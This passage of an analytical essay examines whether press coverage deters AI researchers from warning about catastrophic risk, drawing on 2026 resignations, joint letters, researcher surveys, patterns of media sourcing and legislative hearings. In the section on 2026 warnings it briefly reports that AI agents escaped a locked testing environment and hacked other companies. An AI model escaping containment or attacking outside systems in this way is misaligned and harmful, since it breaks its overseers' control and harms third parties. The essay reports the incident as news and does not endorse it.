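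The statement's short introduction said "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks. The organizers wanted to create common knowledge, so that worried people would know about one another and know that the others knew too. They did not explain what made speaking difficult, and they mentioned journalists only as one of the groups increasingly discussing AI's risks. A public list of worried professors would help more with a fear of looking foolish to colleagues than with a fear of being misquoted, because it would not make reporting more accurate.

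### The warnings of 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 Steven Adler, who had just left OpenAI, warned that AI companies were taking a risky gamble with humanity (Fortune, 2025). In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team, warning that the world was in peril. Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI at about the same time and explained why in an essay for *The New York Times* (10News, *AI safety shake-up*).

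On July 21, 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier," which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing the automation of AI research. The letter had 1,134 signatures that day, according to a copy of the list saved on GitHub by akrolsmir (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026), and 1,324 a few days later, according to Willison (2026).

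Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on September 8. He wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives," in a post reproduced by Revkin (2026) in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*. The post had more than 100 million views within days, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared with 6.1 million for a similar post by Jan Leike when he left OpenAI in 2024. Coxon began a round of interviews the day he posted, according to Fortune (2026).

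Two people still at Anthropic supported Coxon the same night. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team there, said that senior employees were generally the most concerned. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes all three.

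Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks earlier and meant to write about it eventually, but Coxon's resignation "made me want to say more now," he writes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). The statements by Benton, Hubinger and Marks are good evidence that one public warning can prompt others, but weaker evidence that press coverage does, because Hubinger and Marks were answering a colleague's post that they could read directly.

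In October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, explained in *The Atlantic* why he had quit. He wrote that AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough," according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He also complained that OpenAI's trial-and-error approach guarantees periodic failures, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures.

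Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told the UN Security Council in September that AI agents were behaving in "unacceptably dangerous ways" (Bengio, *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). On October 8 he went further and asked researchers who put safety first to leave the leading companies (Bengio, 2026, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*). Days later he and Geoffrey Hinton were among 400 scientists calling for an international regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

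| Date | Joint statement | Who signed | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | AI extinction risk should be a global priority | Scientists, executives and public figures | Hundreds |
| June 2024 | AI employees should be free to warn about risks | Current and former AI company staff | 13 |
| July 2026 | Governments need tools to slow AI development | AI company staff | 1,134 on the first day |
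| October 2026 | The world needs an AI regulator | Scientists | 400 |

Hundreds of people will now sign public warnings about AI. The numbers do not form a proper trend, though, because the statements made different claims and different people were invited to sign each one.

Most of the individuals who spoke out in 2026 wrote the first version of their warning themselves. Coxon, Hubinger and Marks posted on X, Benton published a newsletter, and Hitzig, Robinson and Bengio wrote essays. Hinton, by contrast, explained his departure from Google to a newspaper reporter in 2023 and then objected to how the article presented his motive. An interviewer cannot distort an essay before it appears, so more warnings do not necessarily mean that researchers trust journalists more.

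The coverage of Coxon's resignation was alarming, but much of the alarm came from the researchers. The Axios headline about AI killing all humans closely followed what Hubinger had written, so it was not sensational. The article was slightly less accurate in saying all three researchers warned that AI could destroy humans "this decade," since Hubinger's estimate covered the next ten years. When researchers make dramatic statements and reporters repeat them, dramatic coverage and public statements will rise together even if the coverage doesn't affect anyone's willingness to speak.

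### How deterrence could be hidden

The number of researchers who speak publicly can rise even as each becomes less willing to speak. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, 300 of them are worried about catastrophe, and one in ten of the worried group speaks publicly, which makes 30 speakers. The field then triples in size, advances in AI raise the worried share to half, and sensational coverage cuts the worried group's speaking rate to one in 20. The number of speakers rises to 75, but it would have been 150 without the coverage.

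To detect this, we would need to know what share of worried researchers spoke in each year. The nearest figure is for a single day and covers all employees, including those who aren't worried. Andrew Trask compared the July signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn and found that about 4 percent of employees had signed, ranging from 9.8 percent at Anthropic to 1.9 percent at Google and DeepMind. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces his figures. The rest presumably include people who disagreed with the letter, never saw it or were afraid to sign it, but nobody knows how many of each.

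Events also gave researchers new reasons to speak. The July letter came after an incident in which people lost control of AI agents, which Sam Altman said had affected him viscerally. Lichtenberg suggests that public anger about data centers had made people more receptive to Coxon's warning than to earlier ones. A researcher who still dreaded talking to reporters might have decided that the danger, or the chance of being heard, now justified an unpleasant interview.

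Many of the best-known speakers had less to lose than their colleagues. Hinton and Bengio are too famous for one bad article to ruin them. Coxon told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his equity there would have vested. He gave up that money, but then had no Anthropic shares to protect. He still owned equity in OpenAI, which he criticized just as harshly. Hubinger and Marks took more of a risk by speaking while employed, but both led research teams, and a new hire might not expect the same tolerance.

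Bengio and Coxon give reasons for researchers' silence that have little to do with the press. Bengio writes that he used to minimize other researchers' warnings because he couldn't face the possibility that his life's work might do harm. He calls this motivated reasoning and says the release of ChatGPT made it impossible to keep up. Coxon said in a *Time* interview, which also appears in The Bhutanese, that he discussed his decision to leave with many colleagues and that most seemed to share his worries. He thought they stayed because they saw the race to build more powerful AI as inevitable and believed the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible.

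Coxon did mention the press in his resignation post, writing that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If he is right, some of the most influential people in AI give reporters a milder view than they give colleagues. But this is one former employee's description of other people's motives. People can also want to sound sensible without expecting a lurid headline, though years of Terminator pictures could have made them more anxious to avoid sounding as if they were describing a film.

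Reporters also hear things that never become public statements. Axios wrote that its journalists had been talking to dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI for months, and that these people sounded increasingly frightened. Someone who talks to a reporter but won't be named has been deterred from speaking publicly, though not from talking to the press. They may fear their employer far more than being misquoted.

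### What a joint letter protects, and what it leaves out

Researchers who would never speak alone may sign a joint letter. Suppose ten researchers would each sign a warning only if the other nine did. If each waits for someone else to go first, nobody signs. An organizer who asks them privately and publishes only when all ten have agreed gets ten signatures, even though they are all still as afraid of speaking alone as they were before.

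Several signers of the July letter saw it roughly this way. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed to help establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, thought coordination would become possible once people in rival laboratories, and in China and the United States, saw that the others also wanted to slow down. Google and OpenAI employees made a similar argument in an earlier letter about military uses of AI. They wrote that US government pressure on AI companies would work only "if none of us know where the others stand," as TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports.

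The 2023 extinction statement has worked this way too. Three years later, Benton cited the company leaders who had signed it as proof that fear of extinction was not a fringe view inside their companies. But a list has to be current to help people find one another, and soon after the statement came out, one supporter complained that new signatories' names weren't appearing.

A letter also protects its signatories from some of the hazards of an interview. Its text is fixed and they don't have to answer questions, so a reporter cannot draw them into an offhand remark about killer robots. Critics will mostly pick out the famous names among the hundreds of signatories. Reporters can still make a mild text sound apocalyptic, as they did with the 2015 letter, but its signatories could point to what they had signed.

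Even with this protection, 267 of the 1,134 people on the first day's list, or nearly a quarter, withheld their names. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist had signed the letter, and both companies publicly endorsed it, so signing was hardly an act of rebellion. Some of the unnamed signers may have signed before they knew of this support, and others may have worried about strangers, future employers or immigration officials. The list gives only their employers, so it doesn't show whether any of them withheld their names to avoid the press.

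This safer way of speaking out reveals less about what each researcher thinks. Only 70 signatories added a public comment, and they disagreed on many points. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" that humanity had to slow down to survive. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought a badly planned attempt to slow AI could do more harm than good, and signed because he wanted any attempt to be planned properly. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, expected the most likely outcomes to be good. The headline figure includes all four, although they agreed only on the need to prepare.

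Organizers choose vague wording partly to get more signatures. The 2023 pause letter called for restrictions on AI, and Elon Musk was the only leader of an AI company who signed it, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* The extinction statement used much more frightening language but asked for no restrictions, and the leaders who hadn't signed the pause letter did sign it. Executives seem to have been more willing to say that their technology might cause human extinction than to promise to stop building it.

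Mowshowitz thinks the July letter won broad support because it asked only for preparations, avoided the word "pause" and did not spell out the threat to human existence. Nate Soares of MIRI considered this "softpedaling" and objected to phrases such as "emerging risks," which a reader might take to mean computer break-ins when a signatory meant human extinction. Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but thought it was worth it. Coxon and Hubinger both signed the letter in July, and by September both were warning about extinction in their own names. Someone who signs a cautious letter can therefore hold a much stronger opinion, which a journalist could discover only by interviewing them.

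### Should safety researchers talk to journalists?

Safety researchers disagree about whether to give those interviews. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, who attended the closed conference in 2015, says many of her acquaintances think journalists are often dishonorable and dangerous. In their view, a researcher should approach journalists only to publicize a specific piece of information, keep steering the conversation back to it, and stay off the record as much as possible.

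Grace does nearly the opposite. She talks to journalists as much as she can, answers their questions, and lets them watch her in odd situations. The *New Yorker* called her an oversharer, which she considered accurate. Out of perhaps hundreds of journalists, she can think of about two whose coverage felt unfair or unfriendly, though she may have forgotten some. She isn't sure her approach would be safe for anyone else.

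Grace wonders whether wary researchers have had worse coverage or simply judge the same coverage more harshly. Someone else might see a lie where she sees an imperfect summary, or take an accurate anecdote as an attempt to make them look weird. People may also differ in how much risk they can tolerate. The prospect of a journalist lying about her doesn't trouble Grace much, because she could say so publicly and other journalists might then want to hear her side. Anyone surveying researchers about their bad experiences would need an independent reader to compare the articles with the interviews. Otherwise, they could mistake a difference in temperament for a difference in journalism.

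Sources who distrust journalists might also cause some of the bad coverage they expect. Grace suggests that journalists can tell when a source sees them as an enemy, and may decide that the source has something to hide. However, she has always been relaxed with reporters, so she can't compare the two approaches from her own experience.

In 2025 a journalist who covers AI argued more forcefully that safety researchers should talk to the press. If they refused interviews, reporters would rely on company publicists and enthusiasts for faster AI development, who are happy to talk. One source can change an article, as when an anonymous former OpenAI employee, in a CNN story about a suicide linked to ChatGPT, connected the death to wider concerns about safety. The journalist also advised employees who might one day become whistleblowers to practice on less important stories, so that they wouldn't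 be calling a reporter for the first time in a crisis.

The journalist thought misquotation was rarer than researchers feared, and that researchers could reduce the risk by choosing experienced reporters. The journalist also thought that an article that misquoted them might still do more good than harm if they had improved the rest of it. The advice is sensible, but it comes from someone whose job depends on sources agreeing to talk, and it includes no figures on how often misquotation happens.

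One reader objected by asking whether it would be honest to use a program that publishes the opposite of what you type one time in ten. Another pointed out that a reporter with a political motive might get the most important tenth wrong. If each accurate statement does one unit of good, the program is worth using only if the average error does less than nine units of harm. Someone explaining spam filters could probably accept that risk, but a researcher discussing human extinction might not, because a reporter could drop the "if" from a conditional statement.

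The journalist replied that reporters hate being caught in a mistake, so errors mostly appear where nobody is checking closely, such as in a hurried explanation of how a language model works. If so, reporters are more likely to get a researcher's main point right than the technical background. The reader was not fully persuaded, and thought reporters sometimes repeat misleading claims that their own side already accepts. The journalist conceded that some coverage of data centers' water use had done this.

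Another reader suggested that researchers record the interview and get the reporter's permission to publish the recording. Anyone could then compare the article with what the researcher said, though this would not prevent a bad headline. The recordings would also provide the evidence that studies of AI coverage have lacked, if researchers also published those of interviews that went well.

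## Which AI researchers does the press quote, and are they typical?

Until 2019, British and American news outlets relied on a few prominent AI academics, many of whom had ties to technology companies, and ignored most others. The study that found this did not record the academics' views on catastrophic risk, so it can't show whether the press favored researchers who were unusually worried about it. Surveys have measured the views of AI researchers more broadly, but headlines have made the results look more contradictory than they are.

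### What AI researchers believe

In autumn 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

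The following summer, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 who answered, 3.4 percent named existential risk, which ranked 16th. Malicious use came first with 10.6 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs.

The two results are compatible because one question asked how likely extinction is and the other asked what worried researchers most. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent may worry more about AI-written propaganda because it is already here. In principle, every researcher in the UCL survey could have given extinction a 10 percent chance, including the 96.6 percent who named something else as their biggest worry.

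The AI Impacts survey contains some evidence that researchers do think this way. More than half of respondents thought six other scenarios deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, including the spread of false information and worse inequality. About 68 percent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome. About a third of all respondents were therefore hopeful overall but still worried about disaster.

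Ranking sixteenth in the UCL survey also makes existential risk seem a less common concern than it was. O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the answers into 51 categories, and even the most common worry appeared in little more than a tenth of them. They counted an answer about the "eventual disempowerment of humans" separately from existential risk, whereas AI Impacts had asked about extinction and permanent disempowerment together. Another 4 percent of answers concerned aligning AI with human values or keeping control of it. Adding these two categories to existential risk, along with those for advanced AI and unspecified safety fears, brings the total to at most 12 percent, since one answer could belong to several categories. That is still a small minority, but about as large as the group that named malicious use.

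The AI Impacts figures have a different weakness, because researchers' forecasts change a lot with the wording of the question. Respondents forecast a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close.

Some researchers think such forecasts are worthless. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, later regretted taking part in the survey because it asked about human extinction without saying how AI would cause it. Thomas Dietterich, who refused to take part, doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risk carefully. Katja Grace told Scientific American that it was still important to know whether most AI researchers considered existential risk a concern. She has a point when it comes to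 judging whether a quoted researcher is typical, because even a hasty guess about extinction, which may be a poor forecast, is evidence of what the person thinks.

### How headlines blurred the difference

In January 2024, news outlets reported the AI Impacts results under headlines that Scientific American described as all variations on the theme that researchers think there is a 5 percent chance AI could wipe out humanity. The figure was the median of 1,321 people's answers to one question, so at least half of them gave 5 percent or less. The mean was 16.2 percent because some gave much higher numbers. Presenting this range of answers as a single belief makes the field appear to agree. The question also covered disempowerment, which the headlines left out, so some respondents may have been thinking of a future in which humanity survives but no longer controls its own affairs.

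Members of the UCL team made the opposite mistake. Karanam's article was headlined "Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not." But the survey had asked for people's greatest worry, and a researcher can be concerned about several things. Karanam was more careful in the article itself, acknowledging that the 3 percent figure "doesn't tell the full story" and that a larger group worried about controlling or aligning advanced AI.

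Whether a quoted scientist seems eccentric can therefore depend on which survey a reader consults. When Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of AI killing everyone at more than 10 percent, he might have seemed to belong to the 3 percent. Yet more than a third of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey had given a figure at least that high. Hubinger was still more alarmed than most of them, because his estimate covered only extinction within the next ten years.

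### Researchers with mixed feelings

Many AI scientists expect the technology to do both a lot of good and a lot of harm. Bao (2022), in *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, asked 2,352 scientists at American institutions in March and April 2022 how likely AI was to have various effects, then used a statistical method to group people who gave similar answers. The largest group, 41 percent, saw both high benefits and high risks. Another 23 percent expected mainly benefits, and 21 percent mainly harm.

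The size of the mixed group seems fairly reliable, but the sizes of the other groups depend on the statistical method used to separate them. Bao later published a version with two colleagues, which is the one O'Donovan and colleagues cite. In that version, the mixed group was almost unchanged at 40.9 percent, but only 9.5 percent expected mainly harm.

Bao's questions covered inequality, concentrated power, personal liberties and jobs, but not extinction, so the results do not show how many scientists feared a catastrophe. They still show how easily a journalist could make a scientist with mixed feelings seem more extreme, by accurately quoting only their hopes or only their fears.

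Researchers may agree with statements that look like opposites. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, including graduate students. (P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Of these, 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If everyone responded to both statements, at least a fifth agreed with both. Someone might well think that newspapers exaggerate a danger and that specialists should still work on it. That person would look like a skeptic or a worrier depending on which statement a reporter quoted.

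These surveys are quickly becoming outdated. Tech Brew (2025) pointed out that the UCL survey came before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Yet *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), published that November, still used the 2023 AI Impacts answers to represent human experts. The same month, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. That suggests widespread unease, but someone can want to slow AI down because of jobs or cyberattacks and give little thought to extinction.

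### Who answers the surveys

About one in seven of the researchers invited to take part in the AI Impacts survey did so, and about one in 13 of those invited to the UCL survey. The results would be badly wrong if worried researchers were much more or much less likely than others to respond.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) surveyed 2,652 people who had published at two major conferences in 2018 and compared those who answered with those who did not. Respondents were more likely to work at universities and had lower h-indexes, a measure of how much a scientist publishes and how often others cite the work. This fits what Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, suggested about the AI Impacts survey. Mitchell, who ignored her invitation, told Scientific American that such surveys probably attract people with less email to answer and people eager to be heard,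 "so more junior people."

If other surveys have the same bias, they underrepresent the famous and corporate researchers whom journalists are most likely to call. A difference between the experts quoted in newspapers and those in a survey could then mean that the press chose unusual people or that the survey missed prominent ones.

### Whom the press mentioned

The best data on which AI academics appear in the news come from the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* The researchers identified the 150 most cited AI scholars at British universities and the 150 most cited at American ones. They then searched 34 British and 80 American news outlets for articles published up to September 2019 that mentioned these scholars in connection with AI.

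| Group | Share of the scholars | Share of academic citations | Share of news mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten most mentioned, Britain | 7% | 9.1% | 76.9% |
| Ten most mentioned, United States | 7% | 7.9% | 70% |
| Scholars with industry ties, both countries | 16% | 18.3% | 64.8% |
| Never mentioned, Britain | 61.7% | 54.7% | 0% |
| Never mentioned, United States | 56% | 52.1% | 0% |

The study found no statistically significant link between how often academics cited a scholar and how often the press mentioned them, but everyone in the sample was highly cited. Two of the 12 most mentioned people were philosophers rather than computer scientists.

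Ties to industry made much more difference. On average, a scholar with such ties received about nine times as many mentions as one without. The gap was larger in a statistical model that adjusted for field, gender, citations and length of career, though its estimates were very uncertain. Companies have large press offices that promote their scientists, which would explain some of the gap. They also hire professors who are already famous, so some scholars may have gained their industry ties because they were in the news.

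Favoring well-known professors with industry ties would not necessarily have made the news more alarming. According to Karanam, about 3 percent of researchers in both industry and academia named existential risk as their greatest worry. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in companies were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. If those professors felt the same way, favoring them would have made the coverage more reassuring.

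### Habit or reluctance?

More than half of these distinguished scholars never appeared in the news in connection with AI. The study acknowledges that some scientists may hesitate to speak to the media, but attributes many of the patterns it found more to how journalists work.

Reporters in a hurry go back to people who have already given them quick, usable quotes. A British technology journalist told the study's researchers that "once you find somebody who has got a plausible manner and speaks well," you tend to stick with them for too long. Journalists also look for sources in other outlets' articles and in press releases. A tabloid reporter admitted rewriting material other reporters had gathered.

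As a result, a mention in the news is poor evidence that someone is willing to talk. A scientist who gave one interview and refused the next ten requests could still appear in a dozen newspapers that copied the interview. A scientist with no mentions may have been willing to talk for years but never been asked. The Reuters Institute did not count requests or refusals, so its explanation is plausible but untested.

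Fear of bad coverage could also have contributed to journalists' reliance on industry sources. A company press officer can choose a friendly reporter, sit in on the interview and complain about mistakes, which may make a corporate scientist feel safer than a professor who deals with reporters alone. If so, journalists who relied on industry were partly quoting the researchers least afraid of speaking to the press.

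### Who gets quoted on extinction

The Reuters data end three years before ChatGPT and cover all kinds of AI news. A reporter writing about extinction might interview very different people than a reporter writing about a new translation app.

In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt argues that reporters covering AI catastrophe draw heavily on two overlapping communities, effective altruism and the rationality movement, without saying so. The rationality movement grew up around LessWrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing. The two communities share donors as well as ideas, and Weiss-Blatt wants reporters to ask who funds the work of anyone who issues a warning.

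This is reasonable advice, and reporters could apply it equally to a reassuring scientist who owns shares in an AI company. But Weiss-Blatt is a determined critic of these communities and does not count how often the press quotes them. Many of the people who issued warnings in 2026 also worked for AI companies, and articles about them usually mentioned their jobs.

Some articles quote experts because those experts are alarmed. Two days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) presented nine AI experts who warned that the technology could kill everyone very soon. The same day, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that the safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. These people were worth quoting, and a news story about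 a warning will naturally include others who agree with it. But a list of nine worried experts doesn't show how many other researchers share their view.

The press may do better to quote the people who have thought hardest about catastrophic risk from AI than to quote typical researchers. Most AI researchers have never studied the subject, and a journalist writing about volcanoes calls a volcanologist, not a random geologist. Field found that the least worried experts were also the least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety.

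However, people often become safety researchers because they are already worried. In Field's survey, respondents rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. Safety researchers averaged 1.6, academics 3.3 and people in industry 3.6. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, most from a single fellowship program, but the gap is wide. A reporter who calls only safety researchers will find well-informed people and hardly any disagreement. Readers can allow for this if the reporter explains what these people work on and how opinion is divided among other researchers.

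### A worked example

Small differences in who speaks and whom journalists quote can add up to a large distortion. Suppose that in a field of 1,000 researchers, 100 are very alarmed about catastrophe, 300 are moderately worried and 600 are little worried. If 10 percent of each group speaks publicly, the groups will have 10, 30 and 60 speakers, the same proportions as in the field.

Now suppose that only 4 percent of the moderately worried and 5 percent of the little worried speak, while the same share of the very alarmed speak as before. Then 10 of the 52 speakers, or 19 percent, are very alarmed. If journalists quote each of them three times as often as each of the other speakers, the very alarmed supply 30 of every 72 quotations, or 42 percent. That is as many as the 600 little-worried researchers supply, although the very alarmed are only a tenth of the field.

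The table shows how the mix of voices changes under these and other assumptions.

| Who speaks, and whom journalists quote | Very alarmed | Moderately worried | Little worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of every group speaks | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| 5% of every group speaks | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| 10% of the very alarmed speak, 4% of the moderately worried, 5% of the little worried | 19% | 23% | 58% |
| The same, with the very alarmed quoted three times as often | 42% | 17% | 42% |
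| 10% of every group speaks, with the very alarmed quoted three times as often | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 3% of the very alarmed speak, 10% of the others | 3% | 32% | 65% |
| The same, with the very alarmed quoted three times as often | 9% | 30% | 61% |

Deterring every group equally leaves the mix of voices unchanged, but deterring mainly the very alarmed reverses the result. This might happen because their warnings are the most likely to attract lurid coverage. If only 3 percent of them speak, they almost disappear from the public debate. If journalists then seek out those few, the two distortions nearly cancel, and the very alarmed get 9 percent of the quotations, close to their true share of the field. A representative mix of voices in the newspapers therefore doesn't prove that nobody has been deterred.

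These rates are invented. The surveys did not ask respondents how often they spoke publicly, but there are a few clues about the real rates. Journalists have a commercial reason to prefer alarming sources. Weiss-Blatt cites the journalist Steve Rose, who said that a *Guardian* article on the worst AI could do had five times as many readers as its companion article on the best it could do.

There is also evidence that worried people are more likely to attend events about extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at one such event at Harvard, using a version of the AI Impacts question. Before the event, their average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment was 50.5 percent, about three times the average among AI researchers. The audience were not a sample of AI researchers, and they chose from ranges and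 answered more than two years after the researchers did, so self-selection probably accounts for only part of the gap.

Among AI scientists, the differences look smaller. Bao asked whether it was appropriate for scientists to take an active part in political debates about issues like AI. Most approved. On a five-point scale, approval averaged 4.15 among those who expected mainly harm from AI, 3.96 among those who expected mainly benefits, and 3.74 among those who expected little of either. If the last group also speaks publicly less often, the press will hear too little from them even if journalists have given them no reason to keep quiet.

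## Do policymakers hear a distorted range of expert views?

Policymakers hear from an unrepresentative group of AI experts. At one well-documented series of US Senate hearings, about half of the witnesses came from technology companies and almost none from campaign groups. But legislators chose those witnesses, and nobody has shown that fear of bad coverage kept researchers from testifying. Governments also get much of their expert advice with little involvement from journalists.

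### Two opposite complaints

Some people who worry about catastrophic risk think officials underrate it because experts have kept quiet or softened their language. MIRI made this complaint in 2024 about people who discussed the danger only with insiders. In a debate late that year, a member of the House of Lords, Britain's upper house, objected to one phrase about the danger as "a very polite way of saying" that AI might eliminate or enslave humanity (Parallel Parliament, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*). A Lords committee had found a "non-zero likelihood" of existential risk, but not in the next three years, which did not reassure the peer. The peer had discussed AI with Geoffrey Hinton in Parliament, so did not have to rely on newspapers for Hinton's views.

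Other people think officials overrate catastrophe because the experts who warn of it are so loud, and neglect present harms as a result. The committee whose report the peer was debating leaned towards this view, and wanted the government to focus less on hypothetical existential threats and more on immediate problems such as copyright infringement and misinformation, according to Computing's *House of Lords report on AI urges more positive vision for LLMs*. The legal technology society SCL reports that the committee thought British policy had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety. The committee also warned of regulatory capture, in which companies influence regulators so much that the rules end up serving the companies.

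Both complaints could be partly right. If most witnesses at a hearing are company executives, legislators may hear too little from independent researchers, whether they study extinction risk or biased software.

### How expert views reach governments

Journalists are only one kind of go-between for researchers and officials. The New Jersey State Policy Lab (2024) also lists think tanks, expert panels and professional associations, and suggests that the most influential may be people already inside government, such as legislators with scientific training. The table shows roughly how much each channel depends on the press.

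| Channel | Who decides which experts take part | Role of the press |
|---|---|---|
| News coverage | Journalists | Essential |
| Public hearings | Legislators and their staff | Fame can earn an invitation, and reporters can attend |
| Closed briefings | The organizers | Fame can earn an invitation, but reporters are absent |
| Open calls for evidence | Mostly the experts themselves | Small, though reporters can read published submissions |
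| Advisory bodies and expert assessments | Governments and the people they appoint | Small |
| Lobbying | Whoever pays for it | Small |

A researcher who refuses every interview could still use most of these channels. They would probably lose the most access to public hearings and closed briefings, because legislators' staff may look for experts among people they have seen in the news. No one seems to have measured how often staff do this.

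### What the House of Lords heard

British researchers complained to Parliament about sensational coverage five years before ChatGPT. In July 2017 a House of Lords committee on AI invited written evidence and received 223 submissions. It also questioned 57 witnesses in 22 sessions that autumn. Its report, *AI in the UK* (2018), describes what it heard about the media.

Many AI researchers and others connected with AI development told the committee that the public had an unduly negative view of the technology. They blamed Hollywood and sensationalist, inaccurate reporting. Some said this coverage drew attention to remote threats such as superintelligence and away from more immediate ones. They feared a public backlash like the one against genetically modified crops in the 1990s and 2000s.

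Journalists accepted some of the blame. Sarah O'Connor of the *Financial Times* said that putting robots or artificial intelligence in a headline guaranteed twice as many clicks, and that some reporters sensationalized the subject to attract traffic.

Other witnesses held researchers responsible. Kathleen Richardson and Nika Mahnič said that scientists often exaggerated AI's potential in order to win prestigious grants. The statistician David Spiegelhalter complained of "utter puff" in the media, but thought that researchers and practitioners were ultimately responsible for clarity. He asked why they weren't working with journalists to get the right stories published. The committee concluded that coverage was important and only occasionally sensationalist, and that the government should not try to influence it.

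These complaints are poor evidence that the press had silenced anyone, because the researchers were giving legislators their opinions in testimony that the committee published online. Those who complained about doom stories wanted the public to worry less about superintelligence, and the committee largely agreed with them. It wrote that there had been "little to no progress" toward AI with broad, human-like abilities. In a passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence?* (2018), by the British think tank The Entrepreneurs Network, the committee called AI's real opportunities and risks "far more mundane, yet still pressing." The think tank objected that the committee was dismissing a danger that Stephen Hawking had taken seriously.

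Sensational coverage could therefore have made researchers eager to reassure Parliament, and so led Parliament to take catastrophic risk less seriously. But many of those researchers may simply have thought superintelligence was far away, and companies had a commercial reason to calm the public.

Companies also had good access to the committee. Its members visited DeepMind, Microsoft's research laboratory in Cambridge and two start-ups, and joined a discussion with more companies at techUK, a trade association. In Cambridge they also met academics who study the opportunities and risks AI may bring over the coming decades.

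### Who testified to the US Senate

A Senate subcommittee held six hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analyzed about 15 hours of testimony from 21 people and classified the witnesses by background. The table covers the witnesses at the first five hearings. The sixth was for insiders, such as Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member.

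| Hearing | Technology industry | Both industry and academia | Academia | Media | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for AI | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Principles for regulation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Legislating on AI | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The future of journalism | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Election deepfakes | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Eight of these 17 witnesses, or 47 percent, came from the technology industry alone. The share rises to 59 percent with the two whom Leach puts in both industry and academia, but one of those is Yoshua Bengio, who was hardly there to speak for technology companies. Only three witnesses came purely from academia. None represented a campaign group, although two represented trade associations for news publishers and broadcasters. (Leach's text says that industry supplied ten of sixteen participants, which does not match the 21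 who testified.)

People alarmed about AI were well represented at the first three Senate hearings, where at least four of the nine witnesses had signed a well-known public warning. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had signed the statement on extinction, and Bengio and Stuart Russell had signed the letter calling for a pause. Amodei, Bengio and Russell were the only witnesses at the second hearing.

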